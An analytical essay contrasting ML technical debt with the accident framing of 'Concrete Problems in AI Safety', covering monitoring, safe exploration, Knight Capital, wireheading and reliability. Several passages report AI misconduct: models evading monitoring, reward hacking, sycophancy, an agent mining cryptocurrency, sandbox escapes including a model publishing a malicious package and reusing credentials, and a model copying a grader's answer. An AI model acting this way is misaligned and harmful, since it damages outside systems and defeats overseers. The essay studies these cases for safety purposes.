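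Anomaly detection is meant to warn operators about unusual events and attempted misuse. Detectors have to raise few false alarms, or operators will stop paying attention. This is hard when hazards are rare. If one event in 10,000 is hazardous, a detector that catches 99% of hazards and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one. In 2021, detectors for large images could not reliably flag even random noise as unusual.

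The second part concerned the information models give about themselves. Operators need to know when to overrule a model, so its stated confidence should match how often it is right, a property called calibration. Its statements about its own knowledge should also be honest. Calibration is close to the engineers' check for prediction bias and has a similar weakness, since the null model in the example is perfectly calibrated. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it was harder to keep models calibrated on data unlike their training data.

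The third part, hidden functionality, has no equivalent in the debt papers. An attacker might train a face recognition system to open a building to anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery. A model may also have abilities that its developers didn't plan, as when larger versions of GPT-3 proved able to do arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that some models might learn to evade monitoring because doing so earned them approval. As precedents, they cited simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they detected a test, and Volkswagen cars designed to cheat emissions tests. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

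The 2021 paper has no separate heading for scalable oversight, but some of the idea survives in its discussion of proxies based on human approval, which a model can satisfy by deceiving people. Hendrycks and colleagues propose systems that would verify statements too difficult for people to check in a reasonable time. They present this as a way for monitoring to contribute to alignment, so monitoring and scalable oversight had begun to merge by then.

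### Two failures that evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes them. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and it sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, and engineers exposed it in August when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

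Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company as saying this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

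The small share of affected requests would have made detection difficult in any case. The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Suppose 10% of answers are normally poor and the bug doubles this to 20% for the requests it affects. The overall rate would rise from 10% to 10.08% at first and to 11.6% at the peak. The company would have to grade about 560,000 answers to distinguish the first increase from chance (at two standard errors), but only about 1,400 to distinguish the second.

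This was a failure of monitoring, since Anthropic had a clear standard. It required its models to give equivalent results on all three kinds of chip it used, and comparing the chips directly needs no human judgement. The compiler bug resembles training/serving skew, because two pieces of code should have calculated the same thing and didn't. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests and by the company's plan to rely more heavily on evaluations instead. Anthropic planned to use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live system, but McAllister also concluded that it needed a continuous signal from users.

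Users were again the first to notice when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse in the spring of 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. One had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning during a session. It had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. Another was an instruction to write more briefly, which had shown no ill effects in several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3%.

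In the remaining change, Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Its tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Most users kept the new default, but many complained, and the company reversed what it called "the wrong tradeoff". This case is closer to the problem of oversight, because the company lacked a good estimate of how much users minded waiting compared with getting worse answers.

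### "Evaluation blindness"

If a reward model can mislead training and an evaluation can miss a bug in live use, perhaps the two are the same failure. In August 2026 the independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj argued this in *Evaluation Blindness*. The term describes a system that is failing while every measurement in use looks normal. In symbols, let *s* be the state of the system and *M* the set of measurements in use:

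δ(*s*, *M*) = 1 if at least one measurement is outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise

A failing system with δ = 0 is evaluation-blind. The blindness is incidental if an available measurement would have revealed the failure but nobody was using it, and structural if no available measurement could have revealed it.

Bajaj gives four examples from training. One is reward hacking. Another is test questions leaking into the training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability. The third is mode collapse, in which each answer looks good but the model has stopped producing varied ones. The fourth is a bug in a popular open-source training library, which averaged a ratio over a whole answer instead of using a separate ratio for each word or part of a word. Training appeared to go well even though the calculation was wrong.

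The definition is clear but less informative than it seems. A failure that no measurement reveals is an undetected failure, so any two undetected failures fit the definition. The opening examples include a lawyer who didn't check invented citations and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and wasn't a machine learning system. The border between the two kinds of blindness is also uncertain. Bajaj calls the library bug structural but lists an audit of the ratios as one way to detect it, which would make it incidental.

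In live systems, 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents, or 53%, were silent, meaning that no alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of the 19 were failures of evaluation, a category that is silent by definition. Without that category, the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share of silent incidents could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%.

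They are not a random sample, since they come from sources such as court records, regulators' documents, company postmortems and the press. These sources favour severe harm, and perhaps also failures that went unnoticed for long enough to cause it. But *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, argues that public records contain too few silent failures because most organisations have no means of noticing them. So it isn't clear whether 53% is too high or too low.

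Bajaj labelled all the incidents alone. An engineer at Meta also labelled 20 of them and agreed every time, but Bajaj discloses that this engineer wrote one of the cited papers. More importantly, the reported agreement covers the type of failure, not whether it was silent, so the headline figure still depends on Bajaj's judgement alone.

The paper also contains errors that a co-author might have caught. A worked example states that a bank's credit system has used 50% of its permitted failures, but the paper's formula gives 5%. The cited title of the fix for the library bug describes the reverse of the change in the text. The address in one reference on silent failures belongs to a paper with a different title, *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026). These errors do not refute the argument, but the 53% is best treated as a rough first count.

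*When Errors Become Narratives* offers narrower but more detailed evidence, from 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a single system of language model agents. The failures that took longest to find occurred between components, such as in the step from stored code to running code, where the debt papers would also have suggested looking. An ordinary silent fault gives the operator no signal, but a language model can turn an error into a plausible account of what happened, a danger that the engineers of 2015 did not face.

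Bajaj is right that teams should question their measurements during training as well as after release. But the distinction between incidental and structural blindness is a reason to treat these as separate problems, because it roughly matches the distinction between monitoring and oversight. For the compiler bug, Anthropic could compare one chip's output with another's, and that check will keep working once it is in place. For reward hacking, the only reference is careful human judgement, which is too expensive to use throughout training. Any cheaper measure that developers add to the reward becomes another target for the model to optimise, as users' thumbs-up ratings did for GPT-4o.

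## Live experiments and safe exploration

Monitoring and oversight cover what a system has already done, but they don't show what an untried action would do. A system that learns from its own choices also gets data only on the actions it takes. Both accounts therefore allow for some trial and error. Sculley and colleagues recommend using a bandit algorithm, or simply adding some randomness, to counter direct feedback loops. Amodei and colleagues start instead from the danger that some of the actions an agent tries may do irreparable damage.

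### What 25 clicks buy

Suppose an ad normally appears in large type and the engineers want to know how it would do in small type. They let a random draw choose small type for 5% of showings. Each time, they log the size, whether the user clicked, and the probability with which the system chose that size. They can then estimate the click rate of any policy (a rule for choosing the size) from the showings where the logged size is the one that the policy would have chosen:

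estimated click rate = (1/*N*) × sum over matching showings of (click / probability)

Of 10,000 showings, 500 use small type and get 25 clicks. Each of those clicks counts as 20 because small type had a one-in-twenty chance of being shown, so the estimated click rate for always using small type is 25 / 0.05 / 10,000 = 5%, give or take about one percentage point. If large type has a 10% click rate, it would have brought 50 clicks in the same 500 showings, so the experiment lost about 25 clicks.

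Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues built a general service around it at Microsoft and described the service in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016). The paper appeared in the same month as *Concrete Problems* and presents the service as an answer to part of the debt paper, including its complaint about feedback loops. The service's simplest way to randomise is epsilon-greedy, in which the program picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε₀ and otherwise follows its usual policy. With ε₀ = 10% and two type sizes, small type gets the 5% in the example.

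The method is useful because one log can be used to evaluate many policies. An ordinary A/B test has to run every policy live, but the same 10,000 showings can also be used to estimate what would happen if only returning visitors saw small type. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation that evaluating a billion policies takes only as much data as 21 A/B tests (21 is about the natural logarithm of a billion).

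This doesn't fully answer the objection from Sculley and colleagues, which was about the number of actions. With 1,000 candidate ads instead of two type sizes, the same ε₀ shows each ad at random once in 10,000 page views, so collecting 500 random showings of each would take five million views. The applications Agarwal and colleagues describe mostly have fewer actions. One chooses how many minutes, from one to nine, to wait before restarting an unresponsive machine.

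The method also depends on an accurate log. Editors at Microsoft's news site MSN sometimes locked an article in place, which could override the program's choice. If an editor switched half of the ads in small type back to large type and the log still recorded the probability of small type as 5%, the estimate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the data would show no sign of the error.

Bing had already tried randomisation on a large scale. Bottou and colleagues randomly raised and lowered the thresholds that decide whether an ad appears in the main column, and collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used these pages to estimate what would happen if the thresholds were about 18% lower, and the estimates closely matched results from a separate group of pages with lower thresholds. Compared with a group without randomisation, the experiment slightly increased the number of ads per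 page but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) used banner ads filled with randomly placed products, and noted that such exploration costs much more in web search. Bing's engineers had experimented much more cautiously, varying a threshold within a moderate range.

### Why the mop is different

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gives epsilon-greedy as an example of a method that makes no attempt to avoid danger. Suppose the cleaning robot has 20 possible movements, one of which puts the wet mop in a socket, and it picks a movement at random 5% of the time. The chance of an accident is 0.25% at each step, but the chance of at least one accident over 1,000 steps is 92%.

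The ad experiment can lose only a limited number of clicks, because each showing loses at most one and the team decides in advance how many showings to risk. When a robot experiments with an electrical socket, the possible loss has no such limit, and the robot may not survive to use what it has learned.

Better logging wouldn't help, because the formula divides by the probability of the action. If the robot never puts the mop in the socket, its log has no information about what happens when it does. Engineers sometimes accept this lack of data. Bottou and colleagues, for example, say certain ad policies are not worth exploring because they are known to attract fraud.

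Safe exploration seems possible because a little prior knowledge is often enough to identify dangerous actions. Amodei and colleagues point out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book instead of a tiger. Designers often write such knowledge into the program, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. But this works only when they can list the dangers beforehand, which is much harder for an agent that runs a power grid.

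### Exploring within limits

*Concrete Problems* reviews several more general methods, and some have close relatives in production.

Risk-sensitive criteria change what the agent tries to maximise. For example, a cautious way of mopping might always earn 10 points, while a fast way earns 12 points 99 times in 100 but loses 100 points the other time.

| | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 10 | 10.88 |
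| Worst reward | 10 | −100 |
| Average minus 0.01 × variance | 10 | 9.64 |

An agent that maximises its worst-case reward, or is penalised for variance, mops more slowly and cautiously than one that maximises average reward. Breck and colleagues suggest a similar rule for production teams, who would refuse to release any model with an error above 5% on an important slice of the data, even if its average error is low. Both rules require an estimate of the rare loss, which a robot that has never put its mop in the socket may not have.

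Another method is to train the agent on expert demonstrations and then let it depart from them only a little. Epsilon-greedy exploration in a live system is similar, with the existing system in place of the expert.

In simulated exploration, the agent makes its mistakes in a model of the world and behaves more conservatively in the real one. The nearest production practice is offline replay, testing a new policy on logged data, as in the type-size example. A log records real outcomes but covers only what the system has tried, and at Bing the uncertainty grew sharply outside the range of thresholds the experiment had explored. A simulator can include untried hazards such as the socket, but its designers may have got the physics wrong.

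Bounded exploration lets the agent act freely where even the worst action is recoverable. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, since a person or another program has time to rescue it. Canary release similarly limits how many people a new model can affect, and the team raises that limit as long as nothing goes wrong. Breck and colleagues recommend this because tests on old data can't guarantee good results in live use. But a canary doesn't limit how much harm each action can do. If a single action could be disastrous, giving the new model 1% of the traffic only makes an early disaster less likely.

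Trusted policy oversight requires a policy the designers already trust and a model of the environment. For example, an agent flying an aircraft may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could still pull out in time. Rollback also relies on something trusted, the previous version of the deployed model, but it happens after the damage and can't reverse physical effects such as water in an electrical socket.

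A person could also approve each risky action. Amodei and colleagues expect this to run into the problem of scalable oversight, since an agent may explore too often or too fast for people to judge its actions. The agent would therefore have to recognise which actions are risky and find something safe to do while it waits for a decision.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital seems hard to fit into a distinction between live experiments, which risk losing a few clicks, and safe exploration, which is about disasters. Sculley and colleagues present its loss of $465 million in 45 minutes as a warning about obsolete experimental code. They cite a press release in which the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), put the loss at more than $460 million and did not mention an experiment.

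The SEC's full order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains what happened. Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The servers still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

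In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. The code reused the flag, or setting, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. When the programme began, flagged orders on that server switched Power Peg back on, and it kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. The router made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

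Power Peg was a discontinued product feature, and the fault was in ordinary hand-written code. The case is good evidence for the debt paper's advice to delete dead code, but much weaker evidence about experiments. We can learn nothing specific to machine learning from it.

The Knight incident is more useful as a test of the safeguards. The staged installation resembled a canary release, but the exchange's programme hadn't started, so Knight apparently couldn't see the new code handle the orders it was written for during those stages. Rollback helps only if the earlier version is safe, and at Knight it made things worse. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

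Knight also lacked effective limits on what its trading system could do. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event.

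Live changes are therefore low-stakes only when both the harm from each action and the number of actions are limited. In the ad experiment, the product limits the harm from each action, and the 5% cap limits the number of actions. Knight had neither limit, even though the trouble started on a single server.

### Agents that left the test

Developers of language model agents now face the safe exploration problem directly, because these agents learn by running commands on computers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says developers must train and evaluate agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and never on the live one. Otherwise exploration may "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." The agent may act on the live system only in production, with limits on its actions and a person to confirm the risky ones. This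 approach combines simulated exploration, action limits and human oversight, and recent incidents show how much it depends on the sandbox staying isolated.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. By comparing the times, the team traced the traffic to episodes in which the agent was running code. Nobody had instructed it to do any of this. The team first learned of the problem from the firewall because it had not been visible in the training curves.

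Other failures occurred during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find a secret hidden on another machine. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

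In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

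Such runs were rare, and the first review found six in 141,006. They were also hard to notice. A fourth incident happened in January but was not discovered until August, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected anything.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the figures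 may not carry over to real systems.

The incidents show that simulated exploration depends on the agent knowing whether it is in a simulation, where it may be reckless, or in reality, where it must be careful. Mythos 5's task was easier to finish if it believed it was in a simulation. The models were not learning from these runs, so they were not exploring in the strict sense, but the same problem would apply to an agent that was. Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation is not always an option. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

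OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of a sandbox that was supposed to be closed, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's investigation also found a possible link to training, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. The mop example leaves out this danger, because the robot gets no reward for shorting a socket. An agent that finds a way round its sandbox may finish its task, and training then reinforces that behavior.

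*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses for training, reports the incident most similar to the wet mop example. Without breaking into anything, an agent ran an ordinary text search through every file it could reach, and one of those files triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Other tasks can share the same infrastructure, so even a search inside the sandbox can damage unrelated work.

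## Technical debt and accidents as two ideas of failure

A DeepSeek agent's text search crashed the kernel. The operating system had a bug that somebody could have fixed earlier, and the agent could not predict what its search would do. An engineer might attribute the crash to technical debt, and a safety researcher might call it an accident. Both would be right, but the engineer would fix the bug and look for others like it, while the researcher would look for a way to make agents more careful with unfamiliar files.

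### Costs, causes and remedies

Technical debt mainly slows a team down. If messy code adds two days to every feature, as in Fowler's example, a team that builds 50 features loses 100 days without any incident to investigate. Sculley and colleagues accept that the debt can be worthwhile, since a team may have sound strategic reasons to build quickly and repay it later. Amodei and colleagues describe no accident that would be worth accepting. An accident can also do all its damage at once, often to people who had no part in building the system. When the harm falls on others, the builders have less incentive to prevent it than to repay a debt that slows their own work.

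The two groups also look for the causes of failure in different places. In the engineers' diagram, debt builds up mostly in the large boxes around the learning code and in the connections between them. The causes in *Concrete Problems* lie mostly inside the small black box, which contains the objective and the learning process. Training data are the main exception, because they reach the learner through the surrounding pipelines. If learning code is 5% of a mature system, the safety researchers were writing largely about that 5%. The objective may take up only one line, but line count doesn't measure how much harm code can do.

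Sculley and colleagues trace glue code and pipeline jungles partly to organisations that keep researchers and engineers apart, so that engineers receive packages they can only treat as black boxes. They recommend mixed teams and a culture that rewards deleting features as much as improving accuracy. Dario Amodei was more comfortable with specialisation. In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, he did not much mind if even a large fraction of the field left the social effects of AI to others, provided that enough researchers worked on them. The two positions are compatible if specialists produce methods that any team can use, but a production team would have to treat a safety method that only specialists understand as another black box.

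The engineers argue from experience. In 2014 Sculley and colleagues reported that a clean-up of one important Google system had removed tens of thousands of lines of unused experimental code, and that a tool for managing inputs let one team delete thousands of lines a quarter. These figures measure how much unused code had accumulated, but not how many failures the deletions prevented.

In the interview that Conn published, Amodei explained his standard to Seth Baum as an "empirical feedback loop", in which researchers suspect a problem, test for it, find out which parts are real and try again. *Concrete Problems* did not yet meet that standard. Amodei described it as an agenda, said experiments would follow, and called one of the cleaning robot examples "a parable". His best real case was Google Photos, which had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. He blamed training data that,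 by his account, included monkeys but nobody with darker skin, and he thought the system should have recognised that it was seeing something new. This is a plausible case of distributional shift, though he offered no test of the explanation.

The groups also had different systems in mind. The engineers wrote about ads, spam and product pages. Amodei and colleagues thought that a system that only makes recommendations to people usually has limited power to do harm, and they were more concerned about machines that control industrial processes. In the interview, Amodei mentioned Google's use of reinforcement learning to manage power in its data centres. He expected many of the failures of such systems to be "quite mundane".

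### The argument for general methods

*Concrete Problems* argues that wrong objectives have common causes, because the same obstacles turn up in unrelated tasks. A painting robot, a cleaning robot and a factory controller should all avoid knocking things over, so a penalty learned on one task might work on the others. The paper therefore favors general research over leaving each objective to its designer and treating every bad one as a lapse in competence.

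This premise is more convincing for side effects than for reward hacking, because reward hacking problems with the same cause can need different fixes. A cleaning robot that can't see under the rug and a chatbot whose users can't check its facts both have partially observed goals, but the robot needs a better camera and the chatbot needs better-informed judges. Amodei and colleagues also chose their own examples, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of bad objectives come from these general causes rather than from carelessness.

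"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" next concedes that ad hoc fixes have often worked, such as the robot helicopter's automatic climb or the replacement of a broken ad system. Such fixes depend on designers knowing what can go wrong, or on mistakes being harmless enough to learn from.

Amodei and colleagues then predict that such fixes will become less adequate as systems become more complex and autonomous. If designers foresee 95% of the ways a system can do harm, they miss one for a helicopter with 20 such ways and 100 for a power grid with 2,000. Greater autonomy also makes each miss more harmful, because there may be nobody able to correct the mistake in time.

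The prediction about autonomy has held up well, as the 2026 incidents with language model agents show. It is less clear that ad hoc fixes have stopped working, since Anthropic thought proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

From these premises Amodei and colleagues conclude that the trend "points towards the need for a unified approach". This is the weakest step in their argument, because the failure of piecemeal fixes would not show that a general method exists. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a general penalty with a badly chosen baseline did even worse than no penalty. Amodei and colleagues themselves offer many partial methods rather than a single one, and they say that even good approaches to side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each system might fail.

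The argument also leaves out the possibility of a general procedure that is not a general algorithm. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems that use machine learning, describes the usual steps in safety engineering. Engineers identify the hazards of a particular system, trace their possible causes, design a mitigation for each hazard, and collect evidence that the mitigations work. The same steps can lead to quite different safeguards for a helicopter and a power grid. But the procedure can't guarantee that engineers will think of every hazard, so the 100 missed ones remain a problem.

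### The argument for simpler systems

Sculley and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. They think the worst problems come from interactions between parts, and a more sophisticated method usually adds parts. So they write that it is rarely wise to accept "massive increases in system complexity" for a tiny gain in accuracy. In 2014 they warned that one of their own remedies for entanglement, a more sophisticated kind of regularisation (an extra term in the training objective), might add more debt than it removed.

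The number of interactions can grow quickly. A live system with ten optional methods that engineers can switch on or off separately has 1,024 combinations to test. With twenty methods, it has more than a million.

Many of the remedies in *Concrete Problems* would add to this total. A second agent that looks for undeserved rewards is another learned model, with its own training data and settings, and it can drift too. The concern is reasonable, since OpenAI believed that a reward added in the sycophantic GPT-4o update had helped weaken the one that was keeping sycophancy in check.

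Safety engineers have had a similar argument about nuclear reactors. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) discuss the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that adding safety devices to a complex system can make accidents more likely. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

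Dulac and colleagues accept the point about backup devices but think Perrow is too pessimistic, because many effective safety measures, such as separating a system's parts, make the system simpler. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and strictly limit how one sector hands an aircraft to the next, so a mistake in one sector is less likely to spread.

The engineers' argument therefore supports trying to remove a part before adding one, but it isn't a reason to avoid safety research. It helps little when the objective is wrong, because deleting code won't stop a robot from breaking a vase that its objective leaves out. Reducing technical debt can also help researchers. After the clean-up at Google, a rewrite with a tighter interface let the team try new algorithms with much less effort and risk to the live system.

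### Glue code, pipeline jungles and configuration debt

The three debts without a counterpart in *Concrete Problems* are not accidents by its definition, because tangled code does not in itself harm anyone. But each can create the conditions that the paper describes.

Glue code can keep a wrong objective in place. Sculley and colleagues note that a general-purpose package can make it harder to adjust the objective function to the task. A team might know that its proxy is poor and still keep it, because changing packages would mean rewriting most of the system. Research on writing better objectives would not help that team. The engineers advise teams to put a common interface around the package or, if the learning code is small enough, to write their own version.

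Pipeline jungles can produce distributional shift even when the world hasn't changed. Suppose one data preparation step matches customers to regions and silently drops everyone without a postcode. The model is then trained without these customers but has to make predictions for them in live use. Testing each step alone may not reveal the gap, and tests of the whole pipeline are often expensive, according to Sculley and colleagues. They would rather redesign the whole process of collecting data, though they admit this takes a major effort.

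Configuration debt comes from settings that record the exceptions in a real system. In the engineers' example, one input was logged incorrectly from September 14 to 17, another doesn't exist before October 7, and a third needs different code before and after November 1. Anyone who forgets the first exception trains the model on four days of bad data. If a system has 1,000 settings and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance of at least one mistake. Sculley and colleagues want teams to review settings as carefully as code and to use tools that show how two models' settings differ.

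A setting can also be part of the objective. In the earlier example with the vase and the omelette, any penalty strength between 2 and 50 gave the right behaviour. If the designer chooses 20 but a colleague types 0.2, the robot will break the vase. This seems to be an accident, since the harm is unintended and follows from a mistake in building the system. But it fits badly under any of the three causes in *Concrete Problems*, because the robot is maximising the wrong objective even though the designer specified the right one. Only the paper's passing mention of implementation errors clearly covers the case. A second person could have prevented the damage by reading the settings file.

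### Wireheading

Wireheading, conversely, is an accident with no obvious counterpart among the debts. An agent wireheads when it tampers with the physical device that computes its reward. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a board-game agent that alters the sensor that counts its score, and they describe reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading.

Suppose an agent can earn 10 points in each of ten games, or make its sensor show 1,000 points without playing. If it maximises the sensor's reading, it will tamper with the sensor. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests one remedy called model lookahead, in which the agent predicts where each plan leads and receives its reward for the predicted result before it acts. Under the original scoring rules, ten wins earn 100 points and tampering without winning a game earns nothing. The designers can also subtract points for planning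 to tamper, which they could not do after the tampering because they would no longer control the reward. The method relies on the agent's predictions being good enough to show that a plan involves tampering.

Technical debt has a principal, the work that would remove the problem, but there may be no such work for wireheading. Amodei and colleagues argue that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace the device that computes the objective. A sufficiently capable agent could therefore pose this problem even if its builders had taken no shortcuts.

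Real cases often mix the two kinds of failure. In one test, OpenAI's o3 returned an answer that the scoring software had already computed. The people who built the test could have put that answer out of the model's reach. Amodei and colleagues agree that careful engineering, including a sandbox between the agent and its reward, may prevent some hacks, but they don't expect it to catch every bug.

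"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers mostly theoretical evidence of wireheading. It cites an artificial environment with a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perceptions to appear to earn a high reward. It proposes more natural versions, such as a physics simulation in which an agent could bend the light around itself.

### Reliability and safety

An accident can therefore happen in a system without technical debt. Safety engineers have long been able to explain why by distinguishing reliability from safety, neither of which guarantees the other. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

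The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is an example. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers hadn't considered how the two would interact.

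The cleaning robot that disables its own vision is a similar case. It could have reviewed settings, tidy pipelines and no unused code. Even if its motors worked and its learning algorithm found the behaviour with the highest reward, the office would still be dirty. Better engineering of each part would not fix this, because it would only make the robot better at avoiding the sight of dirt.

Leveson separates a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry out that mission. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, because production is the mission and not poisoning anyone is a constraint. Amodei and colleagues make almost the same point when they say the designer should have asked for the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". But the plant's engineers can list the poisons they must not release, while a robot's designers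 can't list everything in the room.

In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. In 40 years and hundreds of cases, she had not seen one caused by a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This supports the emphasis on objectives in *Concrete Problems*, since an objective is the closest thing a learning system has to a requirement. But her evidence is one expert's experience, as the evidence in the debt papers is one company's. The word "complete" also makes her claim very hard to refute, because after almost any accident, including Knight Capital's, an investigator can find a requirement that somebody should have written.

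Machine learning also makes the definition of reliability harder to apply. The textbook chapter *Safety* points out that learned models have no meaningful functional specification, and it advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable component. It classes accuracy and robustness as matters of reliability, so much of the research on distributional shift would also be about reliability. But whether a model is reliable still depends on the conditions stated for its use. Leveson doesn't say that a car's brakes have failed if the driver uses them too late. By the same reasoning, a speech recogniser specified for mostly clean speech hasn't failed when it makes mistakes in a noisy factory, because the mistake was to install it there.

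Greater reliability can even reduce safety. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. Similarly, people may check a model less when they trust it more. Suppose a model gives 100 dangerous answers in 10,000, and staff who check every answer catch 90 of them, leaving 10. A better model gives only 20 dangerous answers in 10,000, so the staff stop checking, and all 20 get through, twice as many as before.

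### Debts as hazards

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that is necessary for an accident but not sufficient to cause one. Some technical debts are hazards in this sense, and the same debt can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another.

Sculley and colleagues imagine a company that keeps both old and new product numbers as inputs to a model. A year later, somebody stops filling in the old numbers, and the usual tests don't detect the change because only the model still uses those numbers. The same mistake in the same code could worsen an online shop's recommendations for older products or stop a hospital system from warning staff about dangerous combinations involving older drugs.

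A period without failures can be misleading. If there is a 1% chance each month that somebody will switch off the old numbers, the chance over five years is about 45%. Until somebody does, the debt causes almost no trouble, and the team has little reason to notice it.

Undeclared consumers are another likely hazard, because they create what Sculley and colleagues call a "hidden tight coupling". Dulac and colleagues describe a system as tightly coupled when a change to one part can rapidly affect many others. In Perrow's theory, tight coupling is especially dangerous when the parts also interact in unexpected ways, since a small fault can then spread before the operators understand it. An undeclared consumer meets both conditions, because it depends on a model whose owners don't know it exists.

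An accident can happen even when everyone involved makes sensible decisions. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the schedule had each acted reasonably given what they knew, but they didn't know how their decisions would combine.

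Many debts are not hazards. An untidy program that draws a weekly sales chart may waste a day every month for years without putting anyone at risk, while an unused drug number takes up no time until the warnings stop. A team that ranks its debts only by how much they slow its work would fix the chart program first.

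## Whether ordinary engineering practice is enough for safety

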